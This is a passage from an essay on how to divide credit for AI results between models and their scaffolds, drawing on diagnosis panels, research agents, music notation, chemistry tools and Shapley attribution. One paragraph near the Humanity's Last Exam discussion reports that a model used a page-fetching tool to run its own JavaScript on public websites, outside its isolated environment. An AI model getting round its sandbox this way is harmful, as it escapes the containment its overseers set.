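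*SkillGenBench* (2026) points to another limit of SkillsBench, where the model writes a skill only after seeing the task and uses it immediately. People usually write down a procedure after doing a job several times. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model could build a useful library of skills from experience, without anyone writing procedures for it.

### Screenwriting in stages

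A model can decide whether to follow the procedure in a skill, but in a staged pipeline the program controls this. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022) describes Dramatron, an early example of such a pipeline in the arts.

The user gives Dramatron a log line, a summary of the story in a sentence or two. The program has the language model generate characters from the log line, then a plot as a sequence of scenes with an explicit narrative structure, and then descriptions of the places where the scenes happen. Finally, the model writes the dialogue of each scene from a prompt that includes the characters, place and events generated earlier. The user can intervene along the way.

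Schank had to write down what happens in a restaurant, whereas Dramatron's designers specified only the order in which to write the parts of a script and left the events to the model. The pipeline contains some knowledge of screenwriting, such as creating characters before dialogue, but nothing about any particular story.

Fifteen theatre and film professionals wrote with Dramatron and then gave their views in interviews and a short survey. At a theatre festival, a creative team also performed scripts it had written with the system, and two professional reviewers assessed them. The study presents Dramatron as a co-writing tool for human authors, so the finished scripts are evidence of what a writer and the model can do together. It concludes that generating text in stages helps make it more coherent, especially over a full script.

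That benefit came largely from a limit of the 2022 models, which could read only a few thousand tokens at once, far less than a feature screenplay. A list of characters and scenes gave each call a short summary of everything that didn't fit in the prompt. Current models can read a whole screenplay in one prompt, so they no longer need the stages for this. They might still gain from planning a plot before writing dialogue, as a human writer might. To test this, researchers would have to give one current model the same log lines with and without the stages, and have readers compare the scripts blind. SkillsBench can't answer this question, because an automatic pass-or-fail check can't measure whether a scene works.

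### A panel of doctors played by one model

Medicine has better measurements, because a diagnosis is right or wrong. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The system being evaluated starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks the right question or orders the right test. A separate model grades the diagnosis against the published one, using criteria that physicians wrote, and a program adds up the cost of the tests.

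For the baseline, each model received a prompt of about a dozen lines, with formatting rules for questions, tests and the final diagnosis, and an instruction to ask for enough information. The prompt contained no medical strategy.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, adds a procedure that its developers designed with physicians. A single language model plays five doctors:

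- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
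- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees on a question, a test or a diagnosis. The panel's roles reflect habits of good practice and, as Nori and colleagues describe them, contain no facts about any disease. In MAI-DxO the language model supplies the medical knowledge, which specialists had to enter into MYCIN rule by rule.

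With the short prompt, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case in tests and visits. One configuration of MAI-DxO cut the cost to $2,397 with almost the same accuracy, 79.9%. Another, set up for accuracy, reached 85.5% at $7,184. So the procedure helped o3 mostly by saving money. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Some of that gain came from combining several answers from a model, a technique that isn't specific to medicine.

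Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026 that repeated the test on 304 journal cases and added 325 ordinary emergency-department cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Generalist physicians with reference materials scored 36.1% and 46.8%. Comparing MAI-DxO with the same model alone is more useful for judging the effect of scaffolding.

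| Model | Journal cases, short prompt | Journal cases, MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025 study) | 78.6% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5's testing cost also fell by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, gained the most, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. This fits the usual pattern, in which a scaffold helps a weak model more than a strong one, but GPT-5.5 does not. It is newer than GPT-5 but did worse with the short prompt, and it gained about 15 points from the panel.

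The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, which also reports that the model's costs were slightly lower with MAI-DxO than without. More testing therefore does not explain the improvement, so GPT-5.5 must have chosen its tests better or reasoned better about the results. Since the panel gave it no new medical facts, much of the 15-point gain seems to come from eliciting ability the model already had.

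In the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. A Microsoft spokesman said that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and that the system is also meant to balance accuracy against cost.

In July 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected models to become interchangeable and the value to lie in the layer that orchestrates them (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*). The *Science* study, however, attributes most of the gain in accuracy to the underlying models and only a limited part to orchestration, according to Infobae. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 under the short prompt adds 32 points, while GPT-5 gains about four from the panel.

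### The AI Scientist and its templates

It is harder to write a procedure for research, because nobody knows the result in advance. The AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI and several universities, tries to do this for machine learning, where experiments are programs that a computer can run unaided. It proposes an idea, tests it and writes a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions of the system that differ in how much people prepare.

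Version 1 starts from a code template, a working program that someone has to write for each new research topic. A template might train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The model proposes variations, and the harness discards any that look too much like published work. The model then plans up to five experiments and changes the template's code to run them in order. If an experiment crashes, a coding assistant receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. Finally, the system fills in a blank conference paper section by section.

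Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced version 2 and wrote that it "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". It starts from a broad theme and writes its own code. It tries several versions of an experiment in parallel, marks as faulty any that crash or produce unreadable charts, and builds on the best of the others.

The blog post *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* soon disputed the claim. Its author, lovkush, pointed out that the prompt for generating ideas in Yamada and colleagues' appendix requires that a proposal can start "from the provided codebase". The published software also contained example code that a person seemed to have supplied, and its default experiment name was that of a template from version 1. lovkush concluded that the claim was literally false, but admitted to reading quickly and possibly missing something.

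The objection is narrower than the post's title suggests. Lovkush found generic code for loading data and training a network, which could be used in many projects, whereas a version 1 template was a complete experiment on one question. The human code therefore became less specialised in version 2. Yamada and colleagues describe the difference similarly, calling version 1's code topic-specific and version 2's domain-general.

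More guidance remains in version 2's instructions than in its code. The harness takes every project through four stages:

1. build a simple working prototype
2. tune its settings
3. carry out the main experiments
4. remove parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes

People also wrote the rules for when most stages end. Tuning, for example, must succeed on at least two datasets. When the model writes the paper, it receives tips on each section, a limit of four figures in the main text, and a reminder that the target workshop counts negative results as contributions. These instructions outline a researcher's training and apply across machine learning, but they would be of little use to a historian. Version 2 is therefore still a domain-specific scaffold, though its domain is much wider.

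The *Nature* paper is more measured. It keeps the name "template-free" but describes the mode as working with "much less prior guidance". *The AI Scientist* (2026), from the Vector Institute, one of the institutions involved, says only that version 2 "moves closer to" research without templates.

People's detailed preparation made the system reliable on a few topics. Giving up the templates reduced that preparation and let the system attempt many more topics, but less reliably. In a note on its software page, quoted by lovkush, Sakana AI says that version 2 succeeds less often and does not necessarily write better papers, especially where a strong template is available. Version 1 suits tasks with clear objectives, while version 2 suits open-ended exploration.

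Lu and colleagues also ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025. An automated reviewer, itself built from language models, gave higher scores to papers from newer models, and release date accounted for about half the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). This is evidence that the model matters a great deal inside a hand-built pipeline, but the trend pools papers from both versions of the system and the reviewer is imperfect. On conference papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, where guessing would give about 50%.

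### Human choices as a hidden scaffold

The AI Scientist is best known for a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold. Nobody edited its text, code or results, but people made several choices that led to it.

Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas. They then changed the system prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three of these ideas, ran each through the full pipeline several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. One passed review at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to send out.

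Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the same papers would still have appeared, among others and at greater cost. They are right about the papers, but the success rate would have been lower. If each manuscript has a probability *p* of being good enough, the probability that at least one of *n* independent manuscripts is good enough is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10% and ten manuscripts, it is 65%. Someone who can recognise a good manuscript can therefore get one fairly reliably from an unreliable author. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

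The people who checked the work also found problems the system had missed. In the accepted paper's experiments, about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which makes the results less reliable.

The team published its choices, but in a dispute that began in September 2026, outsiders could not see how much people had steered an AI model's work. On September 23, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system shares some features with CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

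According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picking out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowing them to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains, so Claude's contribution was to recognise the pattern and what it might mean. The system's function in nature was still unknown.

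Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years and had made the central observation more than a year earlier. The group had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for coding and writing. As The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports, Mestre wanted to know whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had been guided to it, partly by his own work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

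If Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's conversations, the finding would be recall and only weak evidence of a general ability to do biology. Anthropic has denied this, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. Its statement about training data does not address the separate possibility of human guidance. Even the prompt as Anthropic described it contained a scientific judgement, because it named reverse transcriptases and so narrowed the search from all genes to one family of enzymes. A longer prompt could have contained much more, such as a suggestion to look at the DNA next to each gene.

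Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the method Claude worked out. Publishing them, along with the agents' logs, would let other biologists see who first suggested looking beside the gene and rerun the search with a vaguer prompt to see whether Claude still finds the pattern.

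## Tools, with music as the main example

A model following a written procedure still does the work itself, but a tool can do part of the work, and sometimes all of it. When an assistant produces a pleasant melody, its language model may have chosen every note, or it may have only sent another program a one-sentence request for one. What we can learn about the model from the melody depends on what the tool contributed.

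### What a tool can contribute

Some tools supply information that the model lacks. The training data of Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model needs a search engine to answer a question about a concert that October. A correct answer shows that the model chose a useful query and understood the page it found, but the facts about the concert came from the page.

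Other tools carry out computations. Moving a long piece from C major to E flat major means raising every note by the same interval, and a model that writes the new version token by token can get any note wrong. A short program makes the change without error. To write that program, a model must have learned what transposition is, even if it can't transpose reliably by itself, whereas a model using a program written by a person only has to recognise when to use it.

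A tool can also check the model's work, which lets the model find and repair mistakes, so the final version can be much better than the first attempt. Passing a check is stronger evidence that the work is good when the check covers more of what matters. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, covers nearly everything that determines whether the proof is correct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof assistant can fill in small routine steps, but the rest had to come from the model and from published mathematics.

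Even with such a strict check, success may not come from the model alone. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* argues that AI results on unsolved mathematical problems also depend on how the system divides a claim into verifiable steps and what outside information it can access. Its audit of public reports of such results found that they left out details needed to separate the model's contribution from that of the system around it.

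Finally, a tool can make the whole product. An assistant that asks another AI system for music and returns the recording has shown only that it can pass on a suitable request.

### Three ways to answer a request for a tune

If a user asks for a cheerful tune, the language model might write it in a text notation, either on its own or with a program that checks or plays the notation. Or the application might pass the request to a separate audio model, a neural network trained on recordings. A user who only presses a play button may not be able to tell whether a program played the language model's notation or an audio model generated the sound.

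Language models can write music without a tool because some notations are plain text. Chris Walshaw proposed one of them, ABC notation, in the 1980s, and folk musicians widely adopted it to share tunes. It works best for a single line of melody. *HNote* (2025) lists harmony and expressive dynamics as ABC's weak points.

Take a tune in 4/4 time with the eighth note as the unit of length, and let its first bar be C2 E2 G2 c2. The letters are pitches, with the small c an octave above the capital C, and each 2 makes a note two units long. A bar-length checker needs only the numbers. If *L* is the unit, *M* the length of a full bar and *d*₁, *d*₂, … the lengths of the notes, the bar is complete when

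*L* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + …) = *M*.

Here the sum is 1/8 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 8/8, which equals 4/4, so the bar passes. If the model had written C2 E2 G2 c, the notes would add up to 7/8, and the harness could report that the first bar is an eighth note short. The model could then lengthen any one of the notes or add a rest. The checker would accept any of these fixes, so the model still has to decide which sounds best.

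This small program is useful because local errors in notation can have large effects. *How Far Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?* (2026) points out that small local errors can invalidate a whole sequence. One missing eighth note can put everything after it out of step with the beat.

The checker doesn't test whether a bar sounds good. C2 E2 G2 c2 spells out a C major chord, a conventional way to open a tune in C. C2 ^F2 B2 ^c2, where ^ raises a note by a semitone, also adds up to eight but would make a strange opening for a cheerful tune. Sixteen copies of the same bar would pass too. The test of rhythm is also incomplete. C2 E3 G c2 passes even if the composer didn't want the uneven middle, and a strict checker would reject the short opening bar, or pickup, that begins many folk tunes.

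Programmers could add rules about scales, leaps and endings. Each rule would put some musical knowledge into a hand-built tool, and with enough of them the system would start to resemble MYCIN. By contrast, a program that plays the notation determines how the piano or violin sounds but not the notes, which come from the model. A listener may credit the model for the sound too.

When a language model uses an audio model as a tool, it might supply lyrics or a description such as "bright, acoustic, with hand claps", while the audio model produces the melody, harmony and performance. The melody is then evidence about the audio model. An assistant could handle text, music and pictures this way without any one of its models being broad. The audio model would have learned from recordings rather than hand-written musical rules, but people would still have added a separate component for each field.

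Anthropic's system card states that Claude outputs only text, so any sound from an assistant built on Claude comes from another program. That program could be a simple player or an audio model, and a log of the tool calls would show which. A user without the log could test this by asking for a small edit, such as changing the third note of the second bar and nothing else. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) uses ABC notation for this kind of work because a program can parse each version and compare it with the previous one. The study adapted a general-purpose model to edit melodies over several turns, using a collection of 216,284 Irish tunes, so its results may not carry over to other styles.

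### How well general models read and write music

Early tests of language models on music were discouraging. *The Music Maestro or The Musically Challenged* (2024) introduced ZIQI-Eval, a set of over 14,000 questions on subjects from theory and performance to the world's musical traditions. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 averaged 58.68 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. In the section called music generation, the model saw the first part of a score in ABC notation and picked the most likely continuation from four options, so the section tested recognition rather than composition.

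*Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?* (2024) had models compose and asked people who could read ABC notation to choose the more musical of two excerpts. Models such as GPT-4 could produce orderly notation but failed to develop motifs (the short ideas that a piece repeats and varies) or build larger forms. The developers of ChatMusician, from the same year, continued pretraining Meta's open model LLaMA-2 on music in ABC notation and then fine-tuned it, so that it could compose without a separate music program.

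In *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?*, Spanio, Torabi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models without giving them any such musical training. Phi-4 is a general model, and the other three specialise in code. LilyPond is a richer text notation than ABC and looks more like program code. A compiler turns it into a printed score or a MIDI file, which lists notes for a synthesiser. Each model received 200 short requests that named a composer, period, form and ensemble.

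Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder and Codestral wrote a file that compiled for 69% to 79% of the requests, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did so for 49%. The compiler served only to grade the files, so the models never saw its error messages. Letting the models use the compiler and try again after a failure could have raised these figures a good deal. If Phi-4's 71% chance of success were the same for every request and independent between attempts, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.29³). The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that fails a hard request once is likely to fail it again.

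In the same experiment, a developer who chose a prompt by compile rate alone would have chosen the one whose output least resembled Baroque music. When Spanio and colleagues put three real Baroque pieces into the prompt as examples, the models' files came closer to a reference collection of Baroque scores, but only 20% to 45% of them compiled. With three simple examples in A minor that the researchers had written by hand, 97% to 100% compiled, but the match with the reference collection was much worse.

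To measure the match, the researchers converted each score into a list of numbers with LilyBERT, a neural network trained on LilyPond files, and computed the Fréchet Music Distance between the two collections:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).

μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary within each, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two collections have the same averages and variation. For Codestral, the distance was 0.96 with no examples, 0.70 with the Baroque examples and 1.75 with the handwritten ones.

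A second measure compared the notes themselves, using simple statistics such as how consistently a piece keeps to a scale. On this measure, the files Codestral produced from the handwritten examples got the best score in the experiment. Spanio and colleagues say the measures conflict because Codestral had settled into a narrow, well-formed kind of output whose statistics happened to fall near the Baroque average. Neither measure can replace a human listener. LilyBERT works from the text of the file, so it may penalise an unfamiliar way of writing LilyPond as well as unfamiliar music.

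The same models read scores very unevenly. They picked the right genre from four options 79% to 96% of the time, but gave the exact number of bars in a piece at most 3% of the time. They were typically off by 37 to 56 bars, and tended to answer with common phrase lengths such as 16 or 32 whatever the score contained. They found almost none of the errors the researchers had planted.

These failures are partly due to the test. The models had to answer at once, in no more than 20 tokens, and even a trained musician would struggle to give the number of bars in a symphony without counting. In ABC-Eval, the earlier benchmark from which Spanio and colleagues adapted their tasks, models that reasoned in writing did about 40% better at finding errors. A short program can also count bars perfectly, so a model that fails this question might answer it correctly every time with a code interpreter. Its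 score would then reflect its programming more than its reading of music.

*MIDI-LLaMA* (2026) reached a harsher conclusion, that general models cannot handle symbolic music without adaptation, after the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-3 described pieces of music very poorly. That conclusion is too strong to draw from two versions of one older model, especially since the unadapted models in Spanio and colleagues' test matched pieces with descriptions 68% to 94% of the time, although choosing a description is easier than writing one.

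*MIDI-LLaMA* addressed this by connecting the language model to MusicBERT, a network trained on musical scores. Judges compared its descriptions of 100 clips with those of a version that read ABC text. They clearly preferred the MusicBERT version for musical understanding, but on 71 clips they couldn't decide which description was more fluent. MusicBERT evidently added musical understanding to a language model that was already fluent.

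All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence of what current assistants can write. They do show that skill with notation consists of separate abilities, and that a model can write a valid score without being able to give its length.

Musical ability also includes hearing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 no credit for rhythm or musical judgment, on tasks such as repeating a rhythm or saying which of two notes is higher. A model can fail these sound-based tasks and still write a good tune in ABC notation. But it cannot play the tune back and notice that the third bar drags, as a composer at a piano would, and a tool that checks bar lengths does not make up for that.

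### A chemistry set and a general workshop

People building an assistant for one field can give it tools made for that field. In *ChemCrow* (2023), Bran, Cox and colleagues connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including programs that convert a chemical's name into its structure, predict the product of a reaction, plan a synthesis and check whether a compound is explosive. GPT-4 chose which tool to use next and interpreted the results. The system used an automated laboratory to make an insect repellent and three catalysts.

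Much of ChemCrow's chemistry expertise was in its tools. The reaction predictor, for example, was a separate model trained on chemical reactions. GPT-4 supplied the plan and enough chemistry knowledge to interpret the tools' output. Adapting ChemCrow to music would have required a new set of tools.

A successor, ChemToolAgent (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), had 29 tools and more mixed results. The tools helped with specialised jobs such as predicting how to synthesise a molecule. On general, exam-style chemistry questions, the agent did not consistently do better than the same model without tools, because those questions depended more on reasoning correctly with chemical knowledge.

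The alternative is to give the model a shell or a Python interpreter and let it find or write what it needs. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford, works this way. It has 70 tasks from research in the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, and hidden tests grade the files the system produces. Anthropic ran three models in a pared-down mode of Claude Code: Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Because all three used the same harness, the doubling from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 must come almost entirely from the model.

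Python is a general tool, but its libraries also supply field-specific knowledge. Chemists, astronomers and musicologists have written thousands of free ones, and a model that loads one is using knowledge that people wrote by hand. ChemCrow's designers picked its tools and described them to GPT-4, whereas a model using Python has to identify a suitable library and call it correctly, or write the program itself if none exists. The choice of tool therefore depends more on the model's own ability, even when the library does the same calculation as one of ChemCrow's tools.

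### The same model with and without tools

The simplest way to see what tools add is to give one model the same test with and without them. Anthropic did this on several benchmarks with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The last column of the table gives the normalised gain, which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the tools closed.

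| Test | Without tools | With tools | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in dozens of subjects) | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |
| ArXivMath (problems from new mathematics papers) | 91.3% | 93.9% | 29% |
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |
| BenchCAD (writing code for a part shown in pictures) | 0.437 | 0.843 | 72% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools were web search, page fetching and code execution. They added only 4.1 points, even though search could have supplied a lot of information. The exam's designers chose questions that are hard to answer with a quick search. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Without such precautions, the model could look up the answers, and its score would not measure its competence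 in the subject.

The 2.55-point difference on ArXivMath amounts to only five more correct answers out of 196, since the test had 49 problems with four attempts at each. Mythos 5.1 solved most of these research-level problems without any tools. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the papers may have been in the model's training data, but any benefit from that would come from knowledge stored in the weights, not from the scaffold.

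On Chartography, the tools were a container (an isolated computer) with the image file and standard software libraries, and a program for cropping pictures. None of them supplied the missing values or the answer. They let the model enlarge part of a chart, measure a line's position in pixels and calculate the value it stands for. BenchCAD, which scores how much the part the model produces overlaps in volume with the correct part, used similar tools. The container there may also have let the model run its own code and compare the result with the pictures.

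The large gains on these two tests fit a weakness in visual perception that researchers have found in many models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A tool that lets a model crop and measure parts of a picture may therefore help more than extra time to reason about it.

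Other results from BenchCAD make it hard to credit the tools alone. Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools, at 0.376 and 0.366. With the same tools, Fable 5 reached 0.675 and Opus 5 reached 0.821, so Opus 5 evidently used them much better. Neither Opus 5 nor the tools could have produced its gain alone, so dividing that gain between them would require a rule for sharing credit.

### Whether tools hide a missing ability

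Hendrycks and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, think that tools and similar aids often make AI systems look more general than they are. They define general intelligence as having the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. Models are strong in some of these abilities and weak in others, and engineers use the strong ones to make up for the weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "capability contortions".

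Search is one of their examples. A model that recalls facts unreliably gives better answers when it can look them up, but in their view this hides two weaknesses. The model still can't dependably reach the knowledge in its own weights, and it has no lasting memory that grows with experience. Search often makes up for the first weakness but does little about the second, because retrieving a document is different from learning a user's habits over several months. They make a similar point about very long prompts, which let a model consult an entire code project without remembering any of it the next day. They argue that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general capability.

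Chartography fits this description well. Fable 5.1 reads specialised charts badly but writes code well, so with a container it can use code to crop and measure them. The visual weakness remains, and it should show up in tasks where cropping and measuring don't help, such as following a fast-moving scene. Anyone who saw only the score of 86.2% would probably overestimate the model's visual ability.

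But capable people also use one ability to make up for another. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. The student has to notice the problem before correcting it. The paper also describes Claude Code persisting with a bad strategy in a chess endgame, and attributes this to a lack of such self-monitoring. So whether a workaround counts in the model's favour depends partly on who thought of it. Engineers who route every factual question to a search engine have noticed the weakness themselves, but a model that decides on its own to measure a chart because it doubts its first reading deserves some of the credit for noticing.

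Models can also combine tools in ways that nobody planned. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had to restrict the program that fetches web pages. In internal testing, a model that could fetch any address was able to use this program for computation as well as information, by sending its own JavaScript through public websites that ran the code outside the isolated environment. This was a security problem, but it is hard to attribute the ability to the tool rather than the model.

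Philosophers debated a version of this question long before language models. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. By the same reasoning, a model's ability would include whatever it can do with tools that are always available to it. We already judge accountants this way, since we don't expect them to add up columns by hand.

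Clark and Chalmers count an object as part of a person's mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A script that a model writes during a task, or a file of its own notes, meets these conditions fairly well. A search engine meets fewer of them, because strangers wrote the pages, which may be unreliable. An audio model fits even less well, because it supplies the skill of composing, which the language model may never have had, and a language model that reads and outputs only text can't hear the result.

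Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a mind can depend closely on an object without the object becoming part of it. Someone comparing AI systems can leave that question open and report both scores. The 86.2% is more relevant to a company that needs its charts read, provided the container will always be available. The 42.6% measures what the trained network can do by itself, and some contests forbid tools to get that kind of evidence. Neither score measures how well the model would do with a tool it had never seen, which would be a better test of whether its skill with tools is general.

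## Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

There are several rules for dividing credit between a model and its scaffold, and they can produce different splits from the same scores. Even under a single rule, the split can change if the comparison starts from a different system.

### A two-by-two example

Hu and colleagues collected results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks. Four of these results are enough to show the problem. The two models involved date from 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the numbers are only an illustration.

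| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Gain from OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 66.40% | 13.60 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 70.40% | 5.47 |
| Gain from the newer model | 12.13 | 4.00 | |

Moving from the older model in mini-SWE-agent to the newer model in OpenHands adds 17.60 points. Changing the model first adds 12.13 points, and then changing the harness adds 5.47. In the other order, the harness adds 13.60 and the model adds 4.00. So the model accounts for either 69% or 23% of the same total gain, depending on which change comes first.

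The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes across the settings of the other factor. Let *y*₀₀ be the score of the older model in mini-SWE-agent, *y*₁₀ the score after changing only the model, *y*₀₁ the score after changing only the harness, and *y*₁₁ the score after changing both. Then

main effect of the model = ½ [(*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀) + (*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₁)] = ½ (12.13 + 4.00) = 8.07,

and the same calculation for the harness gives 9.54.

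The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other:

*I* = *y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₁ + *y*₀₀ = 70.40 − 64.93 − 66.40 + 52.80 = −8.13.

The interaction is negative here because the two improvements overlap. Separately they add 12.13 and 13.60 points, a total of 25.73, but together they add only 17.60. Claude 4 Sonnet could presumably complete some repairs in mini-SWE-agent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete only in OpenHands. On BenchCAD, by contrast, the interaction was positive because the tools added 0.156 more to Opus 5's score than to Fable 5's.

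A Shapley share, which comes from game theory, is the average gain from a change over every order in which someone could make the changes. With *n* changes, the share of change *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other changes, |*S*| is the number of changes in it, and *v* is the score after making them. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*. With two changes there are only two orders, so the Shapley shares equal the main effects, 8.07 for the model and 9.54 for the harness. Apart from rounding, they add up to 17.60.

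The rule gets this total by splitting the interaction equally, so it subtracts half of the 8.13-point overlap from the 12.13 points that the model adds on its own. That is a reasonable convention, but the four scores don't show that the model and the harness are equally responsible for the overlap.

### Changing the starting point

The same leaderboard has results for SWE-agent, which gives the model special commands for editing code, and for a harness listed as Tools. These results show how the Shapley shares depend on the choice of start and end points.

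| From | To | Total gain | Model's share | Harness's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands | 17.60 | 8.07 (46%) | 9.54 (54%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands | 8.00 | 5.30 (66%) | 2.70 (34%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet, Tools | 19.60 | 10.67 (54%) | 8.94 (46%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent | Claude 4 Opus, Tools | 20.40 | 12.40 (61%) | 8.00 (39%) |

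Starting from SWE-agent instead of mini-SWE-agent raises the model's share from 46% to 66%, although the models are the same. SWE-agent already supplies much of what OpenHands adds to mini-SWE-agent, so changing the harness adds less. Ending with the stronger Claude 4 Opus instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, both run in Tools, raises the model's share from 54% to 61%.

The model's share of the credit is undefined until someone specifies which model and harness it is being compared with. Starting from no model and no harness doesn't avoid that choice, because the Shapley rule would then split the credit equally for every model and every harness, since neither can do anything without the other. A harness without a model scores zero, and a model that can't see the code would score about zero too, so each would get 35.20 of the 70.40 points that Claude 4 Sonnet scores in OpenHands.

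### Shares of the variance

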